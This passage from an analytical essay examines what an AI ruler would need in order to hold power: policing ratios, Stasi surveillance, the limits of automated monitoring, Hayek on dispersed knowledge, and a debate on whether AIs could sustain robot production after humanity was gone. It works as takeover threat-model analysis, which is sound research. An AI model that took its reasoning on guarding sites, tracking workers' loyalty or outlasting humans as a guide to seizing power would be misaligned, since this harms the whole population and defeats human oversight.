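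Much of the variation probably depends on whether people accept the new rulers. Germany had surrendered, and the American force there had limited aims, such as keeping order and controlling the black market. In Cambodia, the same ratio gave the UN no presence outside the larger towns. An AI that people accepted might therefore need a force no bigger than an ordinary police service, while one they hated might need a force ten times that size.

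These ratios cover both noticing trouble and stopping it, since a patrol can do both. Cameras and software might do much of the noticing, but an AI would still need people or machines to make arrests.

### The Stasi's 280,000 observers

The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, shows how many people it took to monitor a population without automation. It had 91,105 full-time employees at its height, according to the reference publisher EBSCO. The German federal archive's page *The Unofficial Collaborators (IM) of the MfS* puts the number of informers in 1989 at about 189,000, or about one for every 90 citizens. DW's *Citizen Spies* (2008) reports that earlier estimates were 174,000.

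The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 16 employees and informers for every 1,000 inhabitants. At that rate, a country of 50 million would have more than 800,000. This is close to the ratio of security forces to inhabitants in Malaya, although East Germany also had ordinary police and soldiers.

Stasi informers infiltrated opposition groups and reported on colleagues, friends and fellow pupils. On 1 June 1989 the Stasi counted 160 opposition groups with about 2,500 members (*Stasi Report on the Size and Structure of the East German Opposition*, German History in Documents and Images). It had about 76 informers for every member of these groups. Yet its analysts interpreted the groups as foreign subversion rather than domestic opposition, and the Berlin Wall fell five months later.

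The Stasi had identified the individuals well but misjudged the situation. The most important question was how millions of people who belonged to no group would behave once protest seemed possible. A former member of the Stasi's central analysis staff later described the flow of information as a one-way street. Better analysis might not have saved the government, because the Soviet Union was no longer willing to protect it with troops.

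### What automated surveillance changes

Software could do most of the work of the Stasi's clerks and analysts. It could also replace many informers, because people now write down much of what they once said aloud. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) accepts that AI helps a government recognise people it already suspects, filter predictable content and sort leads, but argues that AI is far less reliable at finding unknown opponents among millions of ordinary citizens.

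Part of the reason is the problem of rare events, which also affects an agency screening ships for forbidden cargo. Anastasopoulos and Lian add that someone has to choose how suspicious a person must look before the system reacts. A low threshold punishes innocent people, who may then become opponents, and a high one misses real plotters. The table uses invented figures for a country of 50 million people, 5,000 of them plotters.

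| Plotters flagged | Other people flagged | Plotters missed | Innocent people flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1% | 50 | 500,000 |
| 90% | 0.1% | 500 | 50,000 |
| 50% | 0.01% | 2,500 | 5,000 |

Anastasopoulos and Lian conclude that a perfect police state is "mathematically out of reach", which is true, but a ruler may not need a perfect one. If a ruler acted only against people flagged by two independent checks, each as accurate as the one in the first row, false alarms would fall from 500,000 to 5,000 and the checks would still catch 98 per cent of the plotters. Independent checks are hard to find, because two programs that read the same messages will tend to make the same mistakes.

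People also respond to surveillance by using coded language, leaving their phones at home or moving to private chats, so a model trained on last month's behaviour becomes less accurate. Officials misuse surveillance systems too. During the pandemic, China gave people a coloured health code that determined whether they could travel. In Henan province in 2022, local officials reportedly turned bank depositors' codes red to stop them travelling to a protest. Nationwide demonstrations against pandemic controls took place that November, and the government greatly relaxed the controls on 7 December.

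In Iran, street cameras that identified women without the compulsory hijab didn't stop women from going without it, nor did they prevent protests in all 31 provinces in January 2026. The government survived by using extreme violence, which Anastasopoulos and Lian say may have killed more than 30,000 people. These cases suggest that surveillance can't replace force when very large numbers of people act together. But both governments remained in power, so they didn't need very accurate surveillance to survive.

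### Simplified records and local knowledge

A ruler also has to keep the country producing. Anastasopoulos and Lian connect surveillance to the political scientist James C. Scott's older idea of "legibility". States simplify societies so that officials can count, tax and govern them, for instance by requiring permanent surnames or drawing up land registers. These simplifications leave out what local people know, and the state can do great damage when it forces society to fit them.

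Scott's best-known example is German forestry. From the late eighteenth century, foresters replaced mixed woodland with rows of a single species, often spruce, so that they could easily count the trees and predict the timber yield. The first crop did well, but later ones grew poorly. The foresters' tables left out the undergrowth, fungi and insects that kept the soil healthy, and the new planting had removed many of them.

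An AI wouldn't have to simplify as much as a nineteenth-century ministry did. It could keep a separate record for every tree or farm, so it would have less reason to make them all alike. But it would still lack any information that nobody had recorded, and people would still have reasons to mislead it once the records affected their taxes or freedom.

The economist Friedrich Hayek made a related argument against central planning in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). Much useful knowledge concerns "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as an idle machine, a worker's unused skill or a half-empty ship. This knowledge is scattered among millions of people, and much of it disappears when aggregated into statistics.

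Prices let people use this knowledge without collecting it. If a tin mine closes, tin becomes more expensive. Manufacturers then use less of it or switch to substitutes, and the makers of those substitutes adjust in turn. Hardly any of them need to know about the mine. In control theory terms, a price is a feedback signal that requires very little communication, because each buyer needs only one number to know which way to adjust.

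Hayek also argued that many economic totals stay steady, even when individual quantities don't, because people constantly make small adjustments, such as one supplier stepping in at once when another fails to deliver. A new ruler might conclude from steady output that the economy runs itself. If a takeover frightened suppliers or took away their authority, production could fall even though the machines and the official figures were the same as before.

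### Leaving the economy alone, or planning it

Hayek's argument is about planning an economy, which a ruler doesn't have to do. A ruler can leave markets and officials in place, collect taxes and interfere only where its own interests are at stake. Around 1900 the Indian Civil Service had about 1,000 senior officials, nearly all of them British, for almost 300 million people. They relied on a much larger number of Indian officials, soldiers and landowners, who knew the country and had reasons to cooperate. An AI that came to power by handover would begin in a similar position, with the existing institutions still running.

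This greatly reduces what the ruler must know about production, but the ruler then has to know whether its agents are loyal. It also leaves useful resources in the hands of people who might resist.

Alternatively, a powerful enough AI might be able to plan after all. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that AI weakens Hayek's case in two ways: it turns local know-how into data that a headquarters can copy, and it lets the headquarters process far more of that data. In their model, a headquarters coordinates *N* local units but can process only *K* of them. Central control is certain to produce more value than local control if

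*λ* > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + *α*(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1))

Here *λ* is the factor by which coordination multiplies the value of a local manager's effort, and *α* is the share of that value the manager could produce alone. With 100 units and *α* = 0.1, a headquarters that can process 20 units needs *λ* to exceed 5.5. If AI lets it process all 100, *λ* only has to exceed 1.1.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite companies that have already moved decisions to the centre. In the 1980s the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to tell each shop when to bake and when to hand out samples. Walmart began linking its stores to headquarters by satellite in 1987. But both companies bought their supplies at market prices, so they show only that central planning can work inside a market.

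The model also includes a reason why people might stop gathering local knowledge. A café manager who owns the shop profits from learning what the neighbourhood likes, but has less reason to learn it if headquarters owns everything. Similarly, an AI that took whatever people produced would give them little reason to discover anything useful. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig add that AI may struggle with rare situations for which it has little data, and that communication delays can favour local decisions even in an economy run entirely by machines.

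Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, replies that AI could just as easily spread power. The owner of a café in a chain could use AI for the forecasting and marketing that only headquarters used to do, and might then leave the chain. Goldfarb also doubts that a model of a company can support sweeping conclusions about command economies. If useful AI were widely available, people living under an AI ruler might have their own AI tools, which the ruler would also have to track.

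### Why rulers get bad information

A ruler who delegates work depends on subordinates' reports about it. Subordinates who fear punishment say what they think the ruler wants to hear, as Russia's agents did before the invasion of Ukraine. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, a working paper from the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute, models how this can get worse over time. In the model, repression protects a dictator in the short term but makes losing power more dangerous. The dictator therefore chooses subordinates more for loyalty than for competence, and makes more mistakes.

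Suppose a competent adviser makes a serious mistake 10 per cent of the time and has a 5 per cent chance of joining a plot, while a loyal but less able adviser makes one 30 per cent of the time and has a 1 per cent chance of joining a plot. The loyal adviser is the better choice if being overthrown is more than five times as bad as a serious mistake (0.20/0.04). Being overthrown is almost certainly that bad for a dictator who expects to be killed, but it may not be for one who can retire safely.

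An AI could partly avoid this problem by using copies of itself, which would be equally competent and might share its aims. But the copies would depend on what people said and did in front of them.

AI might make it harder for autocrats to learn what their people think. Farrell, Newman and Wallace argue in *Spirals of Delusion* (2022) that machine learning may give autocrats "a false appearance of consensus" and conceal divisions until it is too late. Frightened people say they are content, and systems trained on their statements learn to treat this as true. In a democracy, critics can point out such errors, but in an autocracy the errors may affect policy, which then produces more misleading data.

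Eddie Yang, a doctoral student, tested part of this argument in a study described in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (Farrell, 2023). Yang took 10 million posts from the Chinese social network Weibo and scored them with a Chinese company's model for detecting politically sensitive content. Because people had censored themselves, the data gave the system few examples of what they might say in a crisis. Adding much more of the same data hardly helped, but adding uncensored posts by Chinese speakers on Twitter improved the system's accuracy significantly.

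Yang's result supports only the part about self-censorship, since the experiment didn't test whether a government would act on the errors. It also suggests that an autocrat benefits from freer countries elsewhere, and an AI that ruled the whole world would have none to learn from. A reader of Farrell's post recalled an old joke that the Soviets would spread communism everywhere except Finland, which they would keep capitalist so that they would know what things cost. An AI could likewise leave some places free so that it could learn from them, but people there could organise against it.

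The Chinese government has lasted since 1949 without especially good data on public opinion. Local officials and informants told it enough, and a united party with close ties to the army helped it survive the problems they missed. A ruler with loyal forces can therefore hold power with less information than one whose soldiers might change sides. An AI whose forces were machines under its full control might be able to hold power despite large gaps in its knowledge.

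### Could AIs keep themselves running?

All of this assumes that the AI still depends on people. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes and a sceptical reader of his essay "Foom and Doom" debated online whether AIs could keep chips, electricity and robots supplied after human trade had collapsed. They set aside exotic technology such as self-replicating nanomachines.

The sceptic in this exchange thought that an AI which disrupted civilisation enough to disempower people would also destroy what it needed to survive. Without constant maintenance, power grids would fail within days and generators within weeks or months. Chips and robots come from long supply chains that depend on trade. The sceptic thought that if AIs hadn't automated the economy first, they would need at least 300 to 3,000 years to be able to sustain robot production for a very long time.

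Byrnes replied with a thought experiment in which everyone on Earth has died and one AI, as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann, is running on a single chip with a solar panel and two remote-controlled robots. Solar panels can last 30 years, and graphics chips reportedly last decades. The robots could collect more of both from houses and data centres, repair each other and build new robots from scavenged parts. With no competitors or deadline, the AI could later make chips with methods that human companies reject as too slow, using huge numbers of simple machines to make up for the low speed.

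The sceptic had assumed the AI would rely on the grid, and conceded that one with its own solar power could rebuild supply chains, though slowly and painfully. They still disagreed about how much computing power the first dangerous AIs would need. This matters because an AI that fits on one chip can run on scavenged parts, while one that needs a data centre has to keep a whole industrial site running.

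Such a colony can grow only if its robots can replace themselves before they wear out. If building a robot takes two years of another robot's work and each robot lasts five years, each can build two or three before it fails. If building one takes six years, the colony dies out. The colony must also grow quickly, because the scavenged equipment is ageing. Going from two robots to a million takes 19 doublings. At one doubling a year that takes 19 years, but at one every two years it takes 38, which is longer than the solar panels last. Nobody in the exchange had figures for these rates, and no robot has yet built a copy of itself from scrap.

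The colony would need little up-to-date information. Objects change location mainly because people move them, so with the people gone, a chip in an office drawer would still be there years later. But the colony would need a great deal of practical knowledge about manufacturing, and some of that knowledge exists only in the habits of experienced technicians, who would no longer be there to ask.

The sceptic's broader point still holds despite the thought experiment. Automating enough of the economy to make people unnecessary takes time, and until then an AI has to keep the human economy working. The sceptic expected a successful takeover to resemble the rise of Stalin, who used an existing position, made alliances and waited, while others kept the country supplied.

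### Ruling people, guarding machines, or preserving nothing

An AI that needs human cooperation has the most to keep track of. It must know whether the people who run mines and power stations will keep working, and it loses some of their cooperation whenever it punishes the wrong person. It can leave the details of production to markets and officials, but the people it relies on could then organize a strike.

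If machines did all the necessary work, the AI could mostly ignore what people thought and guard the machines. A country might have 2,000 essential sites, and 100 guards at each would come to 200,000, a fifth of the 1 million that the rule of thumb gives for a population of 50 million. Detecting someone who approaches a fence is also much easier than judging whether an official is loyal. The AI would still have to track its own production, but it could build sensors into everything it made, and it would not have to rely on reports from people with reasons to exaggerate output.

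An AI that didn't care what survived would need to know almost nothing about governing. Unless it wanted human extinction, it wouldn't have to find the last survivors, a task that seemed very demanding in RAND's study of extinction. But almost any lasting goal requires working computers and electricity, so this case mainly applies to an AI that can achieve its goal quickly or doesn't mind being destroyed afterwards.

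An AI might also need people at first but not later. During that change, it would have to judge the loyalty of the workers building their own replacements. Those workers could still stop the project, so they would have a strong reason to hide what they thought of it.
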